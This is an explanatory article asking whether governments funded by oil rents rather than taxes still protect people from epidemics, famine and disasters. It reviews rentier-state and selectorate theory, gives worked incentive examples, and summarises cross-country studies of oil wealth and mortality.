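# Do governments that do not depend on taxpayers still protect people from mass catastrophe?

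## What it means for a government not to depend on taxpayers

Most governments pay for soldiers, clinics and roads by taxing what their people earn and spend. But a government that owns an oil field, or nearly every factory in the country, can fund itself while taxing households little or not at all. Political scientists have studied such governments since 1970, chiefly to learn whether oil keeps autocrats in office. Much less of that work is about whether they protect whole populations from epidemics, famine, natural disasters and war.

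Interest in that question has grown because some writers argue that AI revenue would free governments from needing their people, as oil supposedly has in parts of the Middle East and Africa. Oil states are the closest existing parallel, and researchers can examine their record on mass death.

### Rents and the resource curse

In economics, rent is income from owning a scarce asset, such as an oil field, that is well above the cost of production. If a barrel costs ten dollars to pump and sells for seventy, most of the difference is rent, which goes to the well's owner. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its population.

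The idea goes back to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy was describing payments that foreign individuals, companies or governments made directly to the state. Oil was the main case because pumping it involved so little of the rest of the economy. Mahdavy ended by remarking that a government with this kind of income could grow without taxing anyone, which left it freer to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to the slogan "no representation without taxation". Foreign aid to a government fits Mahdavy's definition as well as oil revenue does.

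The resource curse is the broader claim that resource wealth worsens a country's growth, government or welfare. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the term in print to the geographer Richard Auty in 1993. Reviewing later research, Ross finds good evidence that one resource, petroleum, makes autocracies last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps set off armed conflict in low- and middle-income countries. But Smith and Waldner argue that the political part of the curse, the link between oil and autocracy, is found almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. In their view, the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of generalising only from cases that lasted.

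Ross's list does not include deaths from epidemics, famines and storms. Even if every item on it is correct, we cannot tell from it whether an oil-funded government vaccinates children or warns villages of a cyclone.

### Four kinds of government

Arguments about governments that do not need their people tend to conflate four kinds of state, which differ in who funds the government and who can remove it.

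Kuwait is a clear example of a resource-funded autocracy. The International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts oil at 19.4 billion of the 22.1 billion dinars of budget revenue in the fiscal year 2024/25, or about 88%. Taxes and fees brought in 0.6 billion dinars, under 3%. Their share falls below 2% if revenue includes the IMF's estimate of investment income from Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, which the budget leaves out. Kuwait has no value-added tax, though IMF staff recommend introducing one at 5%.

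Few rentier states are as pure as that. Oman took about 70% of its 2025 revenue from oil and gas, according to final accounts reported by the business news site Zawya. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplied 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and taxes another 36%, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q2 of FY 2026* (2026). Saudi Arabia still barely meets the definition of a rentier state above, but its government now has some interest in what its residents earn and spend. The same Saudi report lists 171 billion riyals of spending on health and social development and 125 billion on the military, and the security budget includes civil protection. A government can evidently get most of its revenue from oil and still budget for health and civil protection, though spending is a poor measure of lives saved.

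Norway is the usual example of a resource-funded democracy, but it is not a rentier state, because most of its revenue comes from taxes on the rest of the economy. Those taxes brought in 62% of revenue in 2025, while petroleum brought in about 30%, or 693 billion of 2,290 billion kroner, according to the accounts that Norway's Ministry of Finance published with *The Revised National Budget* (2026). The state puts its net petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund and draws on the fund to cover the gap in its ordinary budget. In the 2026 budget proposal, that gap is about 27% of central government spending, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. A democracy that took nine tenths of its revenue from oil would be a much better test of whether dependence on voters can make up for not depending on taxpayers, but such countries are rare.

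Figures for tax revenue can also mislead, because they may include resource rent. In the Norwegian accounts, more than half of the petroleum revenue, 383 billion kroner, is listed as taxes because the state collects it by taxing oil companies, but in substance it is rent. Ross lists royalties, signing bonuses, transit fees and the income of state-owned companies among the other forms such money can take. He considers government revenue from extraction one of the most useful measures in the field and one of the hardest to obtain.

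Command economies, where the state owns most of what produces goods and directs it by plan, raise the opposite difficulty. Their governments can raise most of their revenue through taxes but collect much of it from firms they own. CiberCuba's *2026 Budget in Cuba* (2026) gives Cuba's tax revenue as 349 billion pesos out of 484 billion, or 72%. But state enterprises made roughly four fifths of all business sales in 2025, going by the figures in Radio 26's *Cuban businesses generated net sales of over 1.7 billion pesos last year* (2026), so a large part of that tax comes from the state's own firms. Cuba's system is also changing, as the 2026 budget relies more on private business, and the reform that elTOQUE describes in *Cuba to Move from State Enterprises to a Corporate Model* would replace planners' orders with incentives and regulation.

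North Korea comes closer to having a government that does not depend on taxpayers. It officially has no taxes, and state institutions and enterprises that earn their own income pay into the budget instead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's 'March of Hardship'... This Year's Budget Revenue Up 0.9%*. But BTI's country assessment *North Korea* (2026) describes a mixed economy in practice, in which the regime draws revenue from markets it has co-opted. Unlike Kuwait, a command economy needs labour even if it can do without taxpayers, so it would have no coal if its miners died.

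The remaining kind of government is the autocracy that taxes, and China is the largest. In the first half of 2026, taxes made up 9.79 trillion of 12.10 trillion yuan of general budget revenue, about 81%, according to a Ministry of Finance statement translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026). The tax share of all state revenue is somewhat lower, because the general budget is only the largest of four, as Caixin Global notes in *China posts first fiscal revenue decline since pandemic* (2026), and income from leasing state-owned land, which is a rent, falls in another. But China's rulers still depend on the output of a working population that cannot vote them out, so how they treat their people is evidence about autocracy, not about freedom from taxpayers. The date of the evidence also matters, because China ran a command economy until the reforms that began in 1978.

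### Four reasons to protect people

A ruler may protect people because their output can be taxed (the revenue motive). A ruler who neglects them could also lose power through an election, a revolt or the defection of the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in office (the survival motive). The ruler may need people as workers, soldiers or officials (the manpower motive), or may act because the threat would otherwise reach the ruler and the elite (the contagion motive). Formal models of political survival make some of these motives precise.

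Oil income directly weakens the revenue motive, but it does not stop cholera from spreading to the elite. Its effect on the survival motive could go either way, because a rich ruler can afford more police but can also afford mass co-optation, which means buying the population's acquiescence with welfare, jobs or subsidies. Unless the other three motives are also weak, it does not follow that a government that does not need taxpayers will let people die. The strength of those motives varies by threat. For example, an earthquake in a remote province does not endanger the elite in the way that an epidemic does.

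### Why catastrophe protection is a special case

Catastrophe protection means vaccination, famine relief, disaster preparedness and civil defence, which cut deaths from rare or fast mass threats. Worries about governments that do not depend on taxpayers are more often about schools, pensions and wages, and the reasoning fits those better. Pensions are expensive for as long as the pensioners live, and a school costs money for a decade before its pupils earn anything. A ruler who will never tax those earnings lacks one of the main reasons to pay for the school.

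Vaccines and storm warnings often cost little for each life they save, so a ruler with only a faint reason to care may still fund them. Losing motive could lead a ruler to neglect schools but keep vaccinating people almost as before. If so, evidence that oil states neglect education would be a bad guide to what they do about measles.

Catastrophe protection is also hard to reserve for favourites. Much of it is close to a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can practicably withhold from particular people and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An embankment that keeps a river out of the capital protects the opposition's houses as well as the ministers'. Vaccination protects the child who gets the dose, but it also slows the spread of disease among everyone else, so a ruler who fears infection may have to protect other people too. By contrast, a ruler can give a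 government job to a named supporter and take it back, and will therefore buy more loyalty with jobs than with an embankment.

This tendency has large exceptions. Officials can send grain to loyal provinces and withhold it from others, and they can choose who gets the limited places in a bomb shelter. Famine relief and shelters are therefore probably better evidence of whom a ruler cares for than vaccination is.

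Governments get little credit for preventing deaths, because people cannot see the deaths that were avoided. No parent can know that a particular child would have died, but people can see a new hospital. The survival motive is therefore likely to be weak before a disaster and much stronger afterwards, when the deaths are visible and someone has to answer for them. Elected governments face the same problem, so there is no reason to assume that they prepare well merely because voters could punish them later.

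### Two comparisons, and the trouble with wealth

Where a government gets its money is easily confused with whether its people can vote it out. Kuwait and China are both autocracies but have different sources of revenue, so comparing them can help show the effect of revenue source. Kuwait and Norway both have large oil incomes but differ in regime type, although Norway also relies heavily on ordinary taxes, which makes the comparison less clean. Kuwait and France differ in both revenue source and regime type, so either could explain a difference in how they handle an epidemic.

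Clean comparisons are scarce because oil and autocracy often occur together. Ross found that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, while others find no such effect. If oil prolongs autocracy, it might harm people by delaying when they can vote, even if the loss of the revenue motive to protect them made no difference. A correlation between oil and deaths would not distinguish between these two effects.

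Income also complicates the comparison, and it is probably the complication that misleads people most. Kuwait's output per person was about $30,600 in 2025, by the IMF's estimate. Suppose one government has $1,000 a year to spend per inhabitant and gives 2% of it to vaccination and clinics, while another has $200 and gives 8%. The rich government spends $20 per person and the poor one $16. Children will probably be healthier in the rich country, although its government devotes only a quarter of the share of its budget that the poor one does to their health. A government with plenty of money can therefore get good results even when its motive to protect people is weak. Likewise, a terrible record in a poor or war-torn oil state may owe more to poverty and war than to the absence of taxpayers.

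Some of the benefit comes from outside public health. The Kuwaiti state employs nearly all Kuwaitis, and the IMF estimates that their pay made up about 42% of government spending in 2024/25. Families with secure salaries buy better food, medicine and housing, and fewer of them die, whether or not the government plans for epidemics. Foreigners do much of the remaining work, and because working-age migrants rarely die in any given year, their presence lowers the national death rate regardless of policy.

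A good health record in a rich oil state can show that oil money left people better off than they would have been without it. It doesn't show whether a government equally rich from taxes would have done more, and only that comparison isolates the effect of depending on taxpayers. Health in ordinary years is also a weak test of protection from catastrophe, because a country can have a low child death rate for decades and no working plan for a cyclone, an invasion or a failed harvest.

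## What models of political survival predict

Economists and political scientists have built several models of how rulers would treat their people if they cared only about money and staying in power. The assumption is deliberately harsh, because if even a selfish ruler would pay for vaccines, kindness isn't needed to explain why governments provide them. The models broadly imply that rulers funded by taxes have some reason to keep people alive and productive, but their predictions differ sharply for rulers funded by rents.

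### The stationary bandit

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the best-known account of the revenue motive. It starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed heavily, yet most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Olson argued that a bandit passing through takes everything he can carry, so people have little reason to produce. A bandit who stays and keeps rivals out can steal every year through taxes, and he collects more if people keep working. He therefore takes only part of their income, stops others from killing or robbing them, and pays for public goods when the added tax revenue exceeds their cost. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

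How much a ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of any increase in national income. A ruler who collects a third of each extra dollar will keep spending until the last dollar spent raises national income by only three dollars, which returns just one dollar to him. If his share is 5%, the last dollar has to raise income by twenty dollars. The required gain is one divided by the ruler's share, so as the share approaches zero, no public good can earn back what he spends on it. McGuire and Olson later formalized the argument mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996).

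Olson's ruler has reason to protect taxpayers only if he also expects to stay in office, because an autocrat who will soon fall does better to confiscate what he can. A ruler who expects a short tenure has little reason to prepare for rare threats. If a flood has a 2% chance of happening in any year, a ruler who expects to last five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Ross cites two studies finding that oil wealth prolongs the time authoritarian rulers spend in office, so oil rents could lengthen a ruler's horizon while removing the tax motive for protecting people.

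A government that protects people for their tax revenue also protects them unequally, because it loses almost no tax when a pensioner dies, and a vaccinated infant will pay none for fifteen years or more.

### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that leaders want to stay in power. It describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under a directly elected president, the selectorate is effectively all adults and the coalition is about half of them. In a military junta, both may consist of a few senior officers.

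A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as contracts and cash, or with public goods that reach everyone. Suppose the leader has $1 million to spend, which would give 100 generals $10,000 each or a million voters $1 each. If a health programme that also costs $1 million is worth $50 to every person, the generals will prefer the cash and the voters will prefer the programme. Even a selfish leader therefore has reason to fund the programme if the coalition is the million voters.

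For a given number of supporters, a leader can pay less for loyalty when the selectorate is larger. A challenger may offer the leader's generals more money today but cannot credibly promise to keep them on after taking power. If the new ruler will eventually choose 100 permanent supporters from a selectorate of 10,000, each general has about a 1% chance of being among them. The generals therefore stay loyal for less than the leader could afford to pay, and the leader keeps the difference.

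Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, apply this reasoning to disasters. A leader with very few essential supporters could let large areas flood without harming any of them, whereas a leader who needs half the electorate cannot protect those people without protecting most of the others. Money recorded as disaster spending might train rescue workers and stockpile supplies under one government, but pay officials bloated salaries and buy poor equipment from cronies under another.

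They also distinguish the effect of a disaster from the effect of its death toll. A disaster may endanger an autocrat because angry survivors gather in camps, where protest is easier to organise, but extra deaths among people outside the coalition add little to the danger. Smith put the point more strongly when he told NYU Alumni Magazine that "deaths are actually good for autocrats". That claim is too strong for an autocrat who depends on taxing output, because deaths reduce the output he can tax, but it is more plausible for one who lives on rents.

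The original version of selectorate theory is mainly about who can remove a ruler, so it predicts that a junta will neglect its people whether taxes or oil fund it.

The evidence that coalition size affects public goods is also less secure than the logic behind it. Researchers cannot observe coalition size directly, and the original index gave points for civilian rule, competitive selection of the leader and similar features, which overlap with ordinary measures of democracy. Critics argued in 2008 that the original tests had exaggerated the effect of coalition size. Siverson, Smith and their co-authors replied, conceding the criticism of one statistical technique but presenting new tests and maintaining that coalition size does predict public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) have since built a replacement index in *A new indicator of coalition size*. The dispute matters less for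 catastrophe protection, because coalition size and democracy both concern how many people a ruler has to satisfy.

### Unearned income and the fear of revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution and the source of a government's money to the theory. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a government can spend no more than it receives:

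R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

On the left, R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil rents or foreign aid. The other term is tax revenue. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate and f(g) is output per person, which rises with the supply of public goods, g. On the right, the government buys public goods at price p and gives private goods worth z to each of the W members of the coalition. When R is large compared with tax revenue, a ruler can cut public goods and lose only a small part of the government's income.

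A ruler may want to cut public goods because some of them help people organise. A free press and the right to assemble make citizens more content, but they also make a revolt more likely to succeed. In one simulated country of 10,000 people, leaders with coalitions smaller than 39 face no revolt because citizens lack the means to organise one, and leaders with coalitions above 662 face none because citizens are satisfied. Between those sizes, the leader must supply either more public goods to placate people or fewer to make it harder for them to organise. The simulated leader prefers to cut if the coalition is smaller than 494 and to supply more if it is larger. In most of the simulations, additional free income widened the range of coalition sizes in which leaders cut.

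Oil rents also give citizens a stronger reason to rebel, because they receive little of the money under a small coalition and would receive much more under a large one.

The theory predicts that oil or aid income leads rulers with small coalitions to restrict the goods that help people organise when the threat of revolt is growing. This is narrower than the common claim that oil rulers provide fewer public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the prediction with an index of civil liberties, radio ownership, general strikes and whether governments reported their tax revenue. Where coalitions were smallest and unrest was rising, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. The estimated effect of oil was no smaller where unrest was falling, although the theory predicts no effect there.

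They write that public health does little to help mass movements organise, and they report in a footnote that, unlike the other goods, health measures did not depend strongly on free resources. The footnote gives no figures, but it comes from proponents of one of the bleakest theories about oil money, and it suggests that an oil-funded ruler could censor newspapers while still vaccinating children.

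Censorship could still indirectly weaken protection from catastrophes. Radio stations broadcast storm warnings, and reporters sometimes reveal outbreaks that officials would rather hide. A ruler who restricts communication to prevent a revolt may therefore leave people less safe from a cyclone, even without cutting disaster spending.

Unearned income also appears to make small-coalition rulers safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that additional non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cuts such a leader's risk of removal by about half. For oil alone, they estimate a reduction of about 20%. A safer ruler has less to gain politically from protecting people, although the extra revenue also makes staying in power more valuable.

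### Rentier state theory

Rentier state theory predicts nearly the opposite. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed Mahdavy's idea into a broader account of the Arab oil states. In Eibl and Hertog's summary of this tradition (*From Rents to Welfare*, 2023), oil-rich rulers almost automatically use broad welfare to pacify their people, and the people acquiesce.

In selectorate theory, money spent on people outside the ruler's coalition is wasted unless it prevents a revolt or raises revenue. Rentier theorists instead think that all citizens are worth pacifying and that a sufficiently rich ruler can afford to do it. Kuwait, where most citizens who have jobs work for the state, fits the rentier account much better. But as Eibl and Hertog complain, rentier theorists say little about why a ruler would choose this course. Eibl and Hertog argue that a ruler's generosity depends on the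 kind of opposition he faces.

Mass co-optation also explains some kinds of protection better than others. Families notice free clinics and cheap bread, so these can win loyalty, and vaccination may come with the clinics. A building code wins little loyalty before an earthquake, because until then people mostly find it a nuisance. Co-optation is a weaker explanation for protecting foreign workers too, because a ruler who can deport them has less need to win their acquiescence, even when they make up much of the population.

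### A worked example

A simple example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a protective measure costs 100 and saves output worth 1,000. A ruler who taxes output at 20% collects 200 in extra tax, more than the measure costs. A ruler who lives on rents collects no extra tax. But suppose that staying in office gives this ruler rents worth 10,000, and that the measure cuts the chance of losing them by two percentage points. That reduction is also worth 200, so the ruler should still pay for the measure.

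In general, a selfish ruler pays if

t·B + q·V > C

where t is the tax rate, B the output saved, q the reduction in the chance of losing office, V the value of office to the ruler, and C the cost. With the numbers above, a ruler with only the revenue motive needs a tax rate above 10%. A ruler with only the survival motive needs the measure to cut the risk by more than one percentage point.

Whether a ruler protects people can depend on the size of the threat and the price of the protective measure. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the first ruler has only the revenue motive and taxes at 20%. The second has only the survival motive and holds rents worth 10,000.

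| Measure | Cost | Output saved | Cut in chance of losing office | Worth to tax-funded ruler | Worth to rent-funded ruler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 1,000 | 2 points | 200, pays | 200, pays |
| Cheap vaccine | 5 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 200, pays | 10, pays |
| Famine relief in the capital | 500 | 3,000 | 10 points | 600, pays | 1,000, pays |
| National shelter network | 500 | 1,000 | 2 points | 200, refuses | 200, refuses |
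| Stronger buildings in a remote province | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 200, pays | 10, refuses |

The two rulers differ only on whether to protect the remote province, where an earthquake would destroy a lot of output but cause little political trouble, and where protection isn't especially cheap. Records of this kind of threat should therefore be better evidence of the effect of rents than vaccination records are. Neither ruler builds the shelter network, even though it would benefit the country by more than it costs.

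A real tax-funded ruler also wants to stay in office. If office is worth 10,000 to that ruler too, the original measure is worth 400 to them. Removing the tax term would halve that value but would not change the ruler's decision.

Police spending complicates this calculation. Suppose spending 100 on riot police lowered the ruler's risk of losing power so much that the protective measure could reduce it by only another half a point. The measure would then be worth 50 to the rent-funded ruler, who would refuse it even with plenty of money left. A measure might even increase the risk, making q negative, if the relief committees that distribute food could later organise a revolt.

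Dependence on voters affects a government's incentives more than dependence on taxes does. Olson argues that a ruling majority gains from national income both by controlling tax revenue and by earning a large share of income in the market. Suppose national income is 1,000 and the majority earns half of what is left after tax. At a 20% tax rate, it gets 200 through taxes and 400 through its own earnings. In an oil-funded democracy without taxes, it would still earn 500. The prediction for such a democracy is therefore much more hopeful than for an autocracy with the same oil, even before counting the value voters place on their own lives.

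### Soldiers, workers and infection

Rulers may also need people as soldiers, even if they neither tax nor fear them. Historians have often linked the growth of welfare and public health to mass armies, because a state that expects to fight with millions of conscripts needs healthy young men. In Britain, for example, army doctors rejected large numbers of volunteers as physically unfit during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. A government committee reported on the nation's "physical deterioration" in 1904, and Parliament then authorised school meals in 1906 and required medical inspection of schoolchildren in 1907. The need for soldiers was probably only part of the reason, since the government also depended on taxpayers and voters, and reformers had other arguments for feeding poor children.

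The manpower motive should be weaker in Kuwait, with its foreign workforce, than in North Korea, which has few ways to replace its miners and conscripts. Some formal models assume that the elite needs other people's labor. In *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024), an elite first decides whom to protect from expropriation, and everyone then decides how much effort to put into production. The elite can gain by reassuring people because it wants what their effort produces. If a few thousand engineers at an oil field could supply nearly all of the elite's income, it would have much less reason to reassure anyone else.

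Even a strong need for manpower gives a ruler a reason to protect only the people who can supply it. During a famine, for example, a ruler who needs miners has more reason to feed them than to feed their grandparents.

Fear of contagion can lead rulers to protect even people who are of no use to them. The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan argued that well-off city dwellers in the nineteenth century came to support public sanitation partly because epidemics in poor districts endangered them as well. London's sewers fit this argument. Cholera killed more than 10,000 Londoners in 1853 and 1854, but the city still lacked an adequate sewer system in the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament. Many people at the time believed that foul air carried disease. Within weeks Parliament passed a law to pay for new sewers, although most working men had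 no vote. Legislators also wanted to be rid of the smell, so fear of disease was not their only motive.

The contagion motive weakens if the elite can protect itself separately, for example by leaving the city or drinking from a private water supply. An effective vaccine also weakens it, because the elite can protect itself without vaccinating everybody else. The motive is strongest when a vaccine protects each recipient imperfectly, because the elite's safety then also depends on how many other people have had it.

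### When an elite provides public goods anyway

The model in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) helps show when a ruling elite would pay for protection regardless of how citizens behave. The elite divides tax revenue between a public good and itself. Each unit spent on the public good is worth α (alpha) to the elite. For every unit of diverted money the elite keeps, accountability institutions force it to pass σ (sigma) units to citizens, so its share of diverted money is θ (theta) = 1/(1 + σ).

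Suppose σ is 0.25, so the elite keeps 80% of what it diverts. If a unit of the public good is worth more than 0.8 to the elite, the elite spends everything on the public good, whatever citizens do. If a unit is worth 0.2 or less, the elite always diverts the money.

Between those values, the outcome depends on how citizens respond. In the model, people deciding whether to hide income partly consider what would happen if everyone did the same. They give this consideration a weight of κ (kappa), between zero and one, and report more income when the government spends tax revenue well. If the public good is worth 0.7 to the elite, the elite prefers to steal when κ is low, but once κ reaches about 0.24, the extra tax revenue makes honest spending more profitable.

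Citizens' disgust with the government does not reduce oil output, so the closest case in the model is κ = 0, where revenue stays the same however the elite spends it. The middle range then disappears, and the elite provides only what it values more than the money it could keep. A campaign against an epidemic that threatens ministers' own families might easily meet that condition. For an embankment in a distant province, α could be close to zero for the elite even if it is very high for the people living behind it. The basic model gives both groups the same α, but Muñoz-Sobrado also has a version in which each group has its own.

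This model represents accountability separately from the source of revenue. When a government no longer needs tax compliance, citizens lose their influence through κ, but stronger institutions can still raise σ and make theft less attractive. With σ close to one, the elite keeps only about half of what it diverts, so it will provide any public good worth more than about 0.5 to it. An oil-funded government under effective constraints could therefore provide goods that an unconstrained one would not.

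The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every unit of the public good is worth the same. In practice, the first vaccines and warning sirens usually save more lives per dollar than later ones. A rent-funded elite would therefore be more likely to buy the cheapest protection and stop early than to provide none.

### Predictions for four kinds of protection

The table applies the theories to an autocracy funded by rents. Many entries are inferences, because the theorists rarely discuss particular measures such as shelters.

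| Theory or motive | Vaccines | Famine relief | Building codes | Shelters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bandit (revenue motive) | Neglect, since saved lives bring in no tax | Neglect | Neglect, except at oil facilities | Neglect, except at oil facilities |
| Selectorate theory | Low priority outside the coalition | Food for the army and key supporters first | Weak enforcement, with exemptions for cronies | Places for the coalition |
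| Selectorate theory with unearned income | Little further reduction | Food possible, but with tight control of news and relief groups | Little direct effect, but less exposure of bad builders | Little direct effect, but weaker public warnings |
| Rentier state theory (mass co-optation) | Generous, as part of free health care | Generous food subsidies for citizens | Little reason to enforce them | Little reason to build them before a war |
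| Manpower motive | Soldiers and workers who are hard to replace | The same people first | Barracks and essential workplaces | Soldiers and essential workers |
| Contagion motive | Broad, if the disease could reach the elite | Little, unless hungry migrants could bring disease to the capital | Little, except against fires that spread | Little |

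## Cross-country statistics on oil revenue, autocracy and mortality

If rulers who live on rents neglect their people, we would expect death rates to be higher in oil states than in similar countries without oil, but lower if those rulers buy their people's acquiescence instead. Researchers have looked for a difference using data from most of the world's countries, over periods of up to fifty years. Some conclude that oil raises child mortality, and others that it lowers it. Most of them study life expectancy, infant mortality (deaths before the first birthday) or under-five mortality, because nearly every country has at least estimates of these.

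### Evidence that oil costs lives

In one of the earliest studies, *Extractive Sectors and the Poor* (Oxfam America, 2001), Ross found that states dependent on oil and minerals had exceptionally high child mortality and lower living standards than expected for their incomes.

Dependence can be a misleading measure, though, because it usually means the share of oil or minerals in a country's economy. Suppose two countries each pump $1,000 worth of oil per person. The rest of the economy produces another $1,000 per person in the poor country and $19,000 in the rich one. Oil then makes up half of the poor country's economy but only 5% of the rich country's. More children will die in the poor country, so oil dependence will correlate with child deaths even if oil causes none of them. Even with this bias, Savoia (2023) found only a weak negative relationship between countries' health and their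 long-run average resource rents as a share of GDP.

Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by following the same countries over time. *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* (Wigley, 2017) covers all 167 countries with more than 250,000 people. The method gives each country its own baseline, so lasting differences in climate or colonial history cannot distort the result. Wigley found that countries with little petroleum cut under-five mortality faster than countries with a lot of it. His explanation is close to the revenue motive.

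*Mining away the Preston curve* (Edwards, 2016) reports the largest estimates of harm. The Preston curve is the relationship between national income and life expectancy, which rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Edwards studied why some countries fall below it. To avoid mistaking the effect of poverty for that of mining, he predicted the size of each country's mining sector from its natural endowment of fossil fuels, which no government chooses. Where mining's share of the economy was twice as large, infant mortality was 20% higher on average and life expectancy 5% lower. In a country with 50 infant deaths per 1,000 births, a 20% increase would mean 10 more.

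### Evidence that oil saves lives

In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied 17 countries that had few resources in 1950 and later became rich in them. All did so through oil or gas except Botswana, which found diamonds. Smith compared their progress after extraction took off with that of countries in the same region that stayed poor in resources. GDP per person rose by about 36% relative to those neighbours. For infant mortality, Smith excluded the five richest countries, such as Norway, where few infants die anyway. In the other twelve, mortality was lower by 1.1 percentage points, or 11 deaths per 1,000 births.

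That estimate is shaky because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and because infant mortality in these countries was already falling faster than in their neighbours before extraction began. Smith accepts that the effect may therefore be spurious. As a further check, he compared each country with a weighted mix of neighbours that had matched its earlier record. Six countries ended up with lower infant mortality than their mix, three with higher, and two with about the same. Oil probably helped in more places than it hurt, but eleven countries are too few to be confident of that.

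The study also leaves out the states that best fit the idea of a government without taxpayers. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were already oil-rich in 1950, so Smith could not observe them becoming so. He dropped the United Arab Emirates because Abu Dhabi found oil almost a decade before the country existed. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy among his seventeen countries.

World energy prices offer another way to separate the effect of oil money from that of a country's other characteristics. When the price of oil jumps, a country that depends on oil collects far more rent than one with little to sell, usually through no action of its own. *Short-term effects of national-level natural resource rents on life expectancy* (Lyatuu, Loss and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to 186 countries between 1970 and 2015, in five-year steps, and concluded that extra rents increase life expectancy.

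The size of the increase is harder to determine. In their summary, Lyatuu and colleagues write that a rise in rents of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies) increases life expectancy by 6.72%, which they describe as roughly one additional year gained over five years. But average life expectancy in their data is 65 years, and 6.72% of 65 is about 4.4 years.

Their detailed results support the smaller number, giving an effect of 2.7% for a 100% increase in rents, with a confidence interval from 1% to 4.4%. Even 2.7% is slightly too high for a doubling, because the model relates the logarithm of life expectancy to the logarithm of rents. Doubling rents therefore multiplies life expectancy by 2 to the power of 0.027, which is an increase of 1.9%, or about 1.2 years for the average country. The figure of 6.72% probably describes one standard deviation in the logarithm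 of rents, which would be roughly a twelvefold increase in rents, and few countries see a rise close to that in five years.

The smaller figure is also open to doubt. Lyatuu and colleagues find the gain only when they use energy prices to predict rents, and a plain regression puts the effect close to zero. They report a larger effect in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, but the standard error of the African estimate is more than 200 times the estimate, so it is uninformative. Outside Africa the effect is again close to zero. Higher rents seemed to raise government revenue, but the share of the economy spent on health did not detectably change.

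Angola, one of the countries Lyatuu and colleagues single out, made its largest gains in the periods ending in 2005 and 2010. Oil was expensive then, but a 27-year civil war had also just ended, and the researchers did not adjust for wars.

Other work on oil discoveries found similar long-run results. In *Resource Curse or Malthusian Trap?* (2010), Cotet and Tsui found that health improved more in oil-rich countries than in countries without oil. In *Oil, Growth, and Health* (2013), they linked more valuable oil production to lower infant mortality and longer lives, focusing mainly on outcomes five, ten or more years later.

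Infant mortality may rise in the first few years after a large oil discovery. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* (Grecu and Bataille, 2022) covers discoveries of fields with at least 500 million barrels in 136 countries from 1951 to 2010. Infant mortality was higher by 3.8 deaths per 1,000 births in the year of a discovery and by about two over the following few years. The difference had vanished by the sixth year, and by the ninth, mortality was lower by about 1.4. The estimates for the first and ninth years are only weakly significant. The yearly pattern may also be imprecise, because the United Nations mortality figures rely on interpolation where countries lack annual records.

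An oil field typically takes two to ten years to start producing, so many of the early deaths would have come before the government had much oil revenue. They are therefore hard to explain by saying that the government had lost a reason to protect taxpayers. Grecu and Bataille suggest that men left for jobs in the oil fields, and that the women who took over their work had less time for their children.

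### Comparing oil states with rich countries or with their poorer selves

The studies use different data and methods, but much of their disagreement comes from what they compare oil states with. Because rich countries are healthier, many researchers control for GDP, comparing countries as if their incomes were equal. But oil is often the reason an oil state is rich, so controlling for income leaves one of the main benefits of oil out of the comparison.

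An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

| Country | Income per person | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---:|---:|
| The oil state, if nobody had found oil | $2,000 | 100 |
| The oil state as it is | $10,000 | 60 |
| An equally rich country without oil | $10,000 | 30 |

A researcher who leaves GDP out will find that oil prevented 40 deaths per 1,000 births. A researcher who controls for GDP will find that the oil state has 30 more deaths than it should. They would both be right, because the total effect of oil is the sum of its effect at a given income and its effect through income:

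−40 = +30 + (−70)

The extra income saves 70 children per 1,000, but the oil state saves 30 fewer than an equally rich country would.

This explains how Edwards and Brock Smith could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Edwards compared mining economies with countries of similar income, while Smith compared new oil producers with neighbours that remained resource-poor and did not adjust for oil income. Wigley also judges governments by what they could have afforded, concluding that those in oil-rich countries often fail to use their windfall effectively.

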